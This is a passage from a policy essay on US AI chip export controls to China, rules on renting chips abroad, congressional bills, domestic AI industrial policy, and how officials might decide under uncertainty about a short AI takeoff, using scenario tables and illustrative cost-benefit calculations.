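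The evidence gives less support to the claim that selling American chips to China would weaken its own chip industry. Beijing set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, and Huawei introduced its first AI chips in 2018, four years before the United States imposed broad export controls. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying them, apparently to protect its own chipmakers.

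American controls probably helped Huawei find customers. Before 2022, large Chinese internet companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips, regardless of what their government preferred. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. A company that has lost access once has good reason to keep a second supplier even after sales resume, so neither lifting the controls nor tightening them further would undo their effect.

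Since Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek complained about the American chip ban in 2024, Chinese developers have said repeatedly that they are short of computing power. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less knowledge of the world than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that his team was stretched thin because serving customers took most of its computing power.

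Lin's remark is the most useful of these because it shows that a chip shortage forces a choice between adoption and research. Alibaba chose to serve its customers, so denying China chips may have slowed its frontier research more than adoption, at least in that company.

A developer that is behind has some reason to blame its equipment, so companies' actions are better evidence of need than their statements. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, recently canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips after the American rules changed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A company doesn't usually commit $150 million to chips it doesn't need. The requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest need, though buyers who expect a regulator to cut their orders may ask for more than they want.

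Still, this shortage hasn't pushed China far behind. The evidence suggests it has set Chinese developers back by some months. No one has a good estimate of how many, because no one knows how far behind they would be with unrestricted access.

### Renting chips in other countries

In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly moved up the ranking of importers of advanced American chips. Much of the demand came from China. A BIS rule of October 2023 required a license to export chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't state whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent chips they couldn't buy.

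When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters concluded that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy Blackwell chips without a license. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the subsidiaries had bought them "very likely at scale," according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. BIS responded on May 31, 2026, with guidance that these sales had always required a license, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports. The guidance didn't require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

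The Treasury Department and the National Security Council next wrote an interim final rule on renting chips. BIS (2026) released it on November 16, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

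An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to all such customers of a data center combined, and linked data centers count as one. BIS will decide applications case by case, but it hasn't explained which factors it will consider.

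This threshold is far too low for training frontier models. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Biden rule's mark for a frontier model. DeepSeek used about 2,000 weaker Nvidia chips for the final training run of V3. A Chinese company could still run finished models in many small, unconnected data centers, because data centers serving different customers don't need to work together. The rule therefore restricts training more than use, which fits its stated aim and the fears of people who expect a short takeoff.

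It does restrict some use. A Chinese company that wanted to serve millions of foreign users from one large site would need a license. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video or product to show someone. The exporter must report the arrangement, and systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could help companies like ByteDance keep part of their business abroad.

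The rule requires a chipmaker to collect information on who uses a foreign data center and who owns those users. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the chipmaker knew of a violation unless the chipmaker resolves the doubt before selling. The limit also covers indirect training. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the chips count as access for China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

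Data centers that already provide this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they risk what BIS calls "future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. As the rule is written, a Chinese company could still rent thousands of Blackwells in Virginia. People who want American companies to earn the revenue and remain able to switch off service might welcome that, but those who expect a short takeoff should dislike it nearly as much as renting in Malaysia, since the trained model can be in China before Washington decides to cut the connection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*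 (2026) reports that a group of senators had urged Commerce on November 12 to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Five countries, the Emirates and foreign factories

The rule's license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has one large exception. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need a license if their suppliers report the shipments monthly. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait.

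The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and shipments that involve only companies on an approved list need none. The Legal 500 notes that these terms don't override the limit on serving Chinese customers. An approved Emirati company could import American chips without a license but would still need permission to rent a thousand H100s to Tencent.

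Foreign chip factories now also need a license to ship certain advanced chips if BIS hasn't approved or authorized the designer. Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC have halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licenses. The rule also affects Israeli designers, who can't qualify as "authorized" and will face delays unless BIS has already approved them.

The new rule is much narrower than the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule in most respects. It has no quotas or controls on model weights, and it requires licenses for all buyers in about 45 countries rather than nearly everywhere. A Kenyan company with no Chinese customers can buy as many chips as it can afford, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have counted large orders against Kenya's quota.

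It goes further in one respect. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority for the change, since BIS had supported a bill to grant that authority. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered chips for data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it has told companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. Courts may have to decide whether a company in Johor could have known in 2024 that the rule applied.

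Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". On November 20, Trump said the United States wouldn't allow data centers in other countries "because China will take all of them". That contradicts both the rule and his administration's export program, and he admitted he hadn't briefed his officials on it.

### Megaspeed

Rules about renting and resale work only if Washington can find out where the chips are, and the case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, suggests that this is hard. Megaspeed reportedly made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion worth of AI chips, and American officials suspect that some of them went to China. At CSIS's price, $12 billion would buy about 480,000 H100s. If a tenth of those ended up in China, that would nearly equal the three-year quota that the Biden rule gave India.

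Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and BIS agents inspected the site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues describe, the handover came late in 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the Justice Department doesn't accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing in its public statement. House Democrats are seeking the records.

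On November 23, 2026, at least two years after the investigation began, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans can sell to them. A two-year response might be tolerable in a contest over decades, but in a short takeoff it would come after the chips had been used. People who argue for denying China chips on the basis of a seven-month lead therefore need much faster enforcement, while people who favor sales can reasonably ask what the controls achieve if a smuggler can operate for so long.

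### What Congress may do

Lawmakers have tried several times to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers. The case for it was that chips were scarce, so a lawmaker could support it without any opinion about AGI. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill.

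Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4, 2026, leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to put three other measures in this year's defense bill. Congress hadn't yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions against remote access. Mast's original version gave Congress 30 days to block individual licenses, and his committee approved a version with a two-year Blackwell ban by 42 votes to 2 in January, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported. Lau and colleagues, writing three days before Eastland, described a permanent ban, so the ban's length was uncertain until negotiators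 released the final text.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and others in the industry had said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its tracking software.

The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American controls to foreign companies' sales to China. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies like the Dutch manufacturer ASML could service them with permission. Someone who wants to sell chips to China to slow Huawei could consistently support this act, because Huawei can't expand without a factory to make the chips it designs.

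The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it isn't law (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The act would settle the doubt about BIS's authority over rented computing power. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act may settle some of the same doubt if they become law.

An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in mid-2028. It would be valuable to someone who expects AI to take over AI research by then, but would do little for someone who expects Huawei to be a competitor for decades. The ban would not cover the H200, so BIS could keep approving its export, although Nvidia has stopped shipping it.

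## What does each view ask of industrial policy at home?

Keeping chips from Chinese companies may slow them down, but it doesn't add power stations or engineers in the United States. People who expect a short takeoff want the government to help companies build a few enormous training sites quickly and guard them closely. People who expect AI to spread over decades would rather the government help ordinary businesses use it well.

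### A few huge sites

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2030 to cost about a trillion dollars and draw around 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. A site that size would need new gas wells and power plants, permits within months, and security that could keep out foreign spies, and much of the frontier program follows from these needs. He also expected the government to take a leading role by 2027 or 2028, because he didn't trust a startup to guard superintelligence.

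The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* gave the idea of a state-led project its most official backing. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, and the first of its ten key recommendations was a program to race to AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Congress would let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, which could then borrow and build knowing they had a guaranteed customer. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement. A manufacturer with a DX order for a transformer has to fill it before lower-rated and ordinary orders.

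The commission did not specify a funding amount, and its goal was unclear. It described AGI as at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but also said AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. A program manager would need to know which of the two counted as success.

Money is no longer the obvious reason for a state project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's prices, and four American companies planned to invest roughly twenty times that in 2026 alone. The government could instead use its authority to pool chips that rival companies now hold separately and make suppliers fill the project's orders first, though it can't make a Taiwanese chip factory do the same. Pooling chips would also leave cloud companies with fewer to rent to hospitals and factories, so a large state project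 would slow adoption at home.

Katzke and Futerman worry that if such a project worked, whoever controlled an AI that could overpower other countries would also have unprecedented power inside the United States. They also worry that a fast, secret program would give the public no say in the AI's development. They wrote in December 2024 that the commission's proposal had not yet had much influence on industrial policy, and two years later Congress still hasn't created the project.

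The commission seems to have moved on from the AGI proposal. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, two commissioners whom Axios (2025) interviewed about the proposal in February 2025, now lead the commission, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control the AI stack. The AI and chip recommendations that Radio Free Asia highlighted from the report call for security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and for proof that chip exports to China don't displace American orders. Someone who thinks AGI will never arrive could support both.

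### Help for ordinary firms

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race, and devotes most of the paper to a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. In a newspaper interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he explained that a country has to get breakthroughs from its best laboratories to small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa.

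In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding asked for more support for community colleges, full use of the training programs in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, and applied technology centers that test new methods for industry. He also wanted to expand the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federally supported network that advises small manufacturers through centers in every state.

An extension adviser first gets a company to describe a problem precisely, such as how many loaves a bakery throws away each evening, and then builds a small demonstration that AI can reduce it. The OECD lists extension services among seven ways that public institutions help companies adopt AI, along with research grants and business advice. It finds that firms tend to underestimate how much of their culture and practices they will have to change.

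The workers who do this need different training from AI researchers. The Mercatus Center says that an applied AI workforce, people who can fit AI into businesses of all sizes, requires its own policies. Miami Dade College in Florida teaches students to use AI in a repeatable workflow, to produce results that others can audit, and to explain the human decisions behind them, according to *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce* in Issues in Science and Technology.

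SeedAI's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* describes a workshop of about 100 experts. Participants thought that existing farm extension offices, small business centers, libraries and community colleges could spread AI across the country, but that they lack staff, training and steady funding.

The diffusion program costs little compared with the data center boom, but it is slow. If Washington spent $7 billion a year, about 1 percent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026, it could hire 35,000 advisers at $200,000 each. If each adviser helped ten firms a year, the program would reach 350,000 firms annually. The United States has about six million firms with employees, so helping each of them once would take about seventeen years. It would also be hard to find 35,000 people who understand both AI and an industry such as metalworking.

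CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* says that industrial companies often need custom combinations of software, hardware and organizational change. Hao Chen said in an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School that leading in language models doesn't automatically mean leading in the physical world. A diffusion program therefore has to include robots and sensors as well as courses on using chatbots.

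Klaassen and McDonald also want independent testing of AI systems and credible plans to help workers whose jobs change, because people who distrust AI will resist using it. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The safeguards may well be worth having, but the survey is weak evidence that distrust is holding back American adoption, since Microsoft estimates that the rate of AI use in the United States is nearly twice China's.

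### What a wrong bet would cost

Joseph Webster's comparison of sprinters and marathoners shows how the two groups would make the same choices differently.

| Choice | Sprinters | Marathoners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers | Massive campuses for training | Smaller sites near users |
| Electricity | Any source, as fast as possible; limit rival uses such as cryptocurrency | Solar, batteries and gas now; a bigger grid and new reactors later |
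| Skilled people | Immediate visas for elite researchers | More science and technology teaching at home, and recruits from India and elsewhere |
| Allies | Strict chip embargoes | Long-term partners in AI, including in the Middle East and Africa |

The argument for smaller sites near users is only partly convincing. A signal can cross the United States and return in less than a tenth of a second, so a clerk in Boston wouldn't notice that a chatbot was running in Texas. Distance matters more for robots, vehicles and other machines that have to react immediately. Smaller sites may also be easier to power from the spare capacity of local grids.

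Canceling new weapons, as Webster thought a sprint might require, would free little money at first. The Pentagon asked for about $3.5 billion for its next-generation fighter in fiscal 2026, roughly 0.5 percent of the four companies' planned investment. Production would cost far more in later years, but canceling the fighter now would hardly speed up AI. AI and the fighter are more likely to compete for things that money can't quickly supply, such as skilled workers and electrical equipment. A DX rating for AI would worsen that competition by putting data centers ahead of the military's less urgent orders.

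The other danger is that companies build for AGI and it doesn't come. Webster notes that many of China's AI data centers reportedly stand unused, so even a country that emphasizes adoption can overbuild. American owners could switch a training site to serving customers if there were enough demand. Webster also notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If demand grows more slowly than efficiency, companies will own more chips than they can use.

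Telecom companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed and many went bankrupt. The cable was still useful ten years later. AI chips age much faster, so after an AI bust the lasting benefit would be the buildings, power plants and grid connections.

### What Washington has done

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes measures for both programs. For builders, it proposes faster environmental permits, the use of federal land, keeping existing power plants open, and secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. An order that Trump signed the same day speeds up permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, so it does not cover the small sites that marathoners want.

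The plan also says slow adoption, particularly in large, established organizations, is the main bottleneck. It proposes places where companies can test AI under lighter rules, standards for fields such as health care and farming, retraining for workers, and support for robots and drones. Ding welcomed parts of this but compared it to treating a sprained ankle while the patient is bleeding to death. He thought the administration had done much more to harm the spread of AI than to help it.

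The White House's treatment of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership supports Ding's complaint. The partnership was one of the few federal services already doing what he recommends, and it received about $175 million a year in federal funding. In May 2025, less than three months before the Action Plan named adoption as the bottleneck, the White House proposed ending that funding.

### Where the money goes

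The federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to Webster, compared with $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. The difference has since grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the $725 billion includes foreign sites and some spending unrelated to AI, and the $3.3 billion leaves out what agencies pay for AI products.

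It also leaves out tax breaks. A law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year instead of over several years. At a 7 percent interest rate, the earlier deduction is worth about 2 percent of the price. If the four companies installed $300 billion of equipment in the United States in a year, they would gain around $6 billion, nearly twice the federal AI research budget. The companies building the largest data centers get a great deal of this benefit, though Congress didn't write it for AI.

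The money supports the frontier program much more than the diffusion program, judging by what it buys. It pays for huge data centers full of chips, while very little public money goes to helping small firms. This doesn't prove that investors expect AGI, because the companies also use these data centers to run models for paying customers. The spending would also make sense to someone who expected AI to spread steadily and wanted to be its main supplier.

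Companies mostly made this choice, and the government made it easier. Companies set their own spending, which was already rising steeply before the Action Plan, and the plan had no budget of its own. Washington had also favored large sites under Joe Biden, who in January 2025 ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land for frontier data centers. Trump later replaced that order with his own. Transformer quotes Axios reporters as saying Biden's senior staff told them that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead on AI.

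### The grid as a limit

A shortage of electricity could stop companies from building the data centers they have planned. Klaassen and McDonald report that American electricity demand grew by about 130 terawatt-hours in 2024, while Chinese demand grew by about 600. The American increase equals about 15 gigawatts of continuous demand. Sam Altman's target of 250 gigawatts of data centers for OpenAI by 2033 would require adding about 31 gigawatts a year for eight years, about twice the national increase in 2024.

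A company can build a data center in about two years, but a long transmission line often takes ten, and buyers of large gas turbines and transformers wait years. In PJM, the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, the price that power plants receive for promising to be available rose more than elevenfold between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2026–27, partly because of demand from data centers.

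Some companies have responded by installing gas turbines beside their data centers. This suits a sprint, because the site can open before the grid catches up, but it doesn't help a nearby factory that needs power for new robots. New transmission lines take longer to build but serve both the data center and the factory.

### Measures that serve both

Increasing the electricity supply is the clearest measure both sides can support, provided the power reaches the shared grid. Training more skilled tradespeople is another. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* points out that nobody can wire, cool or open a data center without electricians, pipefitters and welders, and that the Action Plan now treats their shortage as a constraint alongside chips and power. Electricians can also connect automated warehouses. Google gave $10 million in April 2025 to train electricians, so companies evidently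 feel the shortage too.

Skilled immigration also helps both programs, since laboratories need researchers and ordinary businesses need engineers. The Action Plan has no section on it. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers abroad. The fee burdened both programs, but diffusion much more, because a leading AI company can afford it for a researcher it badly wants, while a machine shop can't afford it for an engineer.

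The two sides would find it harder to agree on an American open-weight model. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that the United States had no competitive alternative to Chinese open-weight models at the price and performance customers wanted, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. Supporters of diffusion could welcome a cheap model that any American firm can adapt, but anyone who expects a short takeoff would want to keep it well behind the frontier, because Chinese developers could download it too.

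## What should a government do when it does not know which view is right?

A president who has to decide on chip licenses or data center permits can't wait for economists and AI researchers to agree about takeoff. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the government, propose a way to decide without that agreement. In Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January, they ask three questions:

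- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits for a while and remains far better at some tasks than others?
- Is it easy or hard for a rival to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate American models and sell cheap versions?

### Eight worlds

Two possible answers to each of three questions give eight combinations, which Sullivan and Feldman call worlds.

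| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main advice to Washington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead responsibly, with time for safety |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defenses against AI that many others will have |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses |
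| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Long-term industrial policy and wide use of AI |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the global default |

The advice on export controls differs greatly between worlds. In World One, Washington would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it could enforce them, and work with allies to stop evasion.

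World Three differs only in that copying is easy, and the value of American chip controls there depends on why. If China has good chips of its own, the controls are essentially useless. If Chinese companies rely on distillation or theft, the controls can still give the United States more time. Sullivan and Feldman may underrate the importance of chips in this second case, because a company that copies a model still needs chips to run it.

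In World Seven, AI is bounded, copying is easy and China is racing. Controls would bring little benefit and might hurt American companies competing for foreign markets. Washington would do better to finance American data centers abroad, and perhaps to publish or widely license safe models. In World Five, where copying is hard, controls would slow China, but Washington would have to keep them from hindering American sales elsewhere.

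A strategist who expects superintelligence doesn't have to favor the strictest export controls, because the ease of copying matters too. The third question, whether China is racing, matters less for chips than one might expect. Sullivan and Feldman give specific advice on export controls only for the four worlds where China races, and that advice varies widely among them.

The three questions don't cover timing. If superintelligence arrived in 2045 after a slow takeoff, the country would be in one of the first four worlds, but for many years the best policy might look like the advice for World Five. The answers to the questions also depend partly on what Washington does. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tighter controls can make catching up harder, and that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

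They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then ask what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. They don't say how likely a dangerous world has to be before it should change the decision.

### When does a chip control pay?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to find that threshold. Suppose a strict chip control would lose the United States 1 unit of sales and influence if AI is an ordinary technology, and gain it 9 units if takeoff is short. If the chance of a short takeoff is 5 percent, the United States loses half a unit on average. At 10 percent it breaks even, and at 20 percent it gains 1 unit. The break-even chance is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

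A disagreement about the chance of a short takeoff matters here only if it changes whether an official should support this control. Two officials who put the chance at 15 and 60 percent should both support it, while two who put it at 5 and 15 percent should vote differently, even though their estimates are much closer.

The answer changes if the control has side effects. The rows below add these one at a time, except that the last row's side effect replaces the one in the row above.

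| Assumption | Cost if AI is ordinary | Gain if takeoff is short | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No side effects | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The control gives Chinese chipmakers lasting customers | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Their better chips also arrive in time for the takeoff | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| The control also makes a disaster 5 points more likely | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| The control instead makes a disaster 5 points less likely | 3 | 11 | 21% |

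The second and third rows apply only to the chipmaking that the control causes, not to the growth Huawei would have had anyway.

The last two rows assume that an AI disaster during a short takeoff would cause a loss of 100 units, so a change of 5 percentage points in its probability changes the expected loss by 5 units. The result depends heavily on whether the control raises or lowers that probability, and people disagree about this. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. Abiri expects each country's sprint to leave all of them more vulnerable. Leopold Aschenbrenner would answer that a longer lead gives the United States time to make its systems safe. If the control made a disaster 11 percentage points more likely, it would do more harm than good even if a short takeoff were certain.

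### When does racing pay?

The same tradeoff decides whether two countries race at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose steady or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an accident cost c. A steady country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

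(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The first term is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating alone, and the second is how much better it is to come first than second. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With an accident cost of 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, when they would have got 6 each by holding back. With an accident cost of 3, neither country gains by being the first to break an agreement to hold back. But if one accelerates, the other should too, so the agreement can last only if each side can check what the other is doing.

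If copying is so easy that second place is worth 8 instead of 2, the left side falls to 0.5, and racing is no longer worthwhile even when the loss from accidents is only 1. Aschenbrenner and Jeffrey Ding could therefore agree completely about the danger of accidents and still disagree about racing, because they differ on the value of coming first.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a contest with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. Each country can threaten to race forever if the other cheats. Restraint can then last if AGI is unlikely in any one round and both countries gain more from steady development in the meantime than from a mutual race. People who expect AGI late therefore have more reason to expect an agreement to hold. The model assumes that both governments estimate the risks and rewards in the same way, which is doubtful for Washington and Beijing. It also assumes that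 coming second is never better than coming first, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might be.

### Can a big enough stake justify anything?

In the first chip calculation, raising the gain from 9 units to 9,999 cuts the break-even chance to 0.01 percent. Someone who thinks that losing to China would mean permanent tyranny could use numbers like these to justify almost any policy. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, an explainer on AI safety, describes the philosophical version of this problem. A mugger promises you an astronomical reward later if you hand over your wallet now, and however unlikely you think the reward is, he can promise one big enough to make up for the low odds.

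One reply is that serious estimates put the odds much higher than one in ten thousand. Cunningham and colleagues cite median forecasts of 8 and 20 percent for a sharp acceleration by 2029. A sharp acceleration is not the same as a short takeoff, but governments routinely plan for events with such odds.

That reply isn't enough, because even if a disaster is likely, a particular action may have almost no chance of preventing it, and that chance is what matters. Thornley (2026) makes this point about AI safety in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. For a chip control, suppose that a short takeoff gives the leader decisive power 30 percent of the time, and that the control changes who leads in 5 percent of those cases. The control would then decide the outcome in 1.5 percent of short takeoffs, so the gain of 9 units in the first calculation would require a stake of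 600 units. Anyone who proposes a larger gain should say which of these numbers is too low.

A second reply is that even if the stake is enormous, a short takeoff brings other enormous risks, such as losing control of the AI or nuclear war. If losing control would be as bad as losing to China, a policy that cut the chance of defeat by 1.5 percentage points but raised the chance of losing control by 2 would do more harm than good, whether the stake was 600 units or 600 million. A larger stake would make the net harm larger.

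Governments may not reason this way when they are frightened. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. A government in that position gives far more weight to the danger of coming second than to the danger of the technology itself.

### Which mistakes can Washington undo?

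Washington can reverse a decision to sell chips or to restrict them, but it can't undo all of the effects. Chips already in a Chinese data center will stay there. Customers who have moved their software to Huawei's chips may not come back when American companies are allowed to sell again.

A chip sold in 2026 will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, while a customer lost to export controls could stay lost for decades. The irreversible harm comes from sales if takeoff is short and from controls if AI spreads slowly, so keeping options open doesn't automatically favor either policy.

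Another invented example shows what it depends on. The cost is still 1 and the gain 9, as in the first calculation, the chance of a short takeoff is 10 percent, and the government will know after a year which kind of technology AI is.

- If it sells chips now and bans them once takeoff begins, it gets only part of the gain, say 4 units, because China already has a year's supply. The average gain is 0.4.
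- If it bans them now and lifts the ban once AI looks ordinary, it gets the whole gain in a short takeoff but bears whatever part of the cost is permanent. If 30 percent of the cost is permanent, the average gain is 0.63. If 80 percent is, the average gain is 0.18.

The ban is the better first choice if less than about 56 percent of its cost is permanent. Almost none of the lost H20 and H200 sales returned after Washington changed its mind, which suggests that lost sales are hard to recover, although Beijing's pressure on buyers explains much of that. This doesn't settle what to do next, because a permanent cost that the United States has already paid is no reason to lift a control now.

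Webster would make the marathoners' strategy the default because the government can scale it up or down. Skeptics have few ways to hedge, and if they are wrong, the United States would have to spend more to catch up than it would have spent at the start. Marathoners could also prepare for a sprint, for example by laying the groundwork for a huge AGI data center campus. Permits and power connections cost far less than the chips to fill such a site, and they take longer to get.

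The government can scale up in time only if it notices that it needs to. Webster himself warns that people recognize developments in AI late. If takeoff lasted a year, experts needed six months to confirm it and Congress needed four more to act, the government would have only two months left to scale up.

### Signs that should change the odds

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track progress at the frontier, how fast others replicate it, and changes in Chinese investment. Agencies should also track productivity, because it is the most direct evidence of how fast AI is changing the economy. Someone who puts the chance of a short takeoff at 10 percent should raise it to 25 percent after seeing a sign that is three times as likely before a short takeoff as otherwise.

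- **AI research speeds up and stays faster.** The best measure would be the time it takes to get a fixed improvement, such as halving the computing power needed for a given result. If that time fell by half, and stayed there for a year while research budgets grew at their usual rate, it would be strong evidence of feedback. AI's rising share of the code at Anthropic is much weaker evidence.
- **Rivals take longer to match a breakthrough.** OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 helped rivals simply by proving that the approach worked. If the next comparable breakthrough took Chinese companies a year to match, that would suggest that copying was getting harder, provided their chip supply hadn't shrunk. The clock should start when the American company first has the model, not when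 it releases it.
- **Ordinary firms that adopt AI become much more productive.** Researchers would have to compare them with similar firms that hadn't adopted it, because well-run firms may adopt new technology first. Large gains within a year or two would suggest that AI needs less reorganization than electricity did. Small gains would support Ding's account of how AI spreads, but would say little about a short takeoff, because AI could transform research laboratories before it changed insurance companies.
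- **Chinese chips improve faster after controls tighten.** This would raise the estimated cost of the controls without changing the odds of a short takeoff.

Outsiders have the most trouble seeing the first two signs because they depend on unreleased models. The Institute for Progress recommends that AI companies publish trends in the automation of their research. It also wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. That is a small sum for better information about a choice that affects hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

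Officials should decide beforehand what evidence they would act on and what they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises set just after someone develops AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave its first builder an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. It would be much better to settle that definition before a crisis.

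### Resilience

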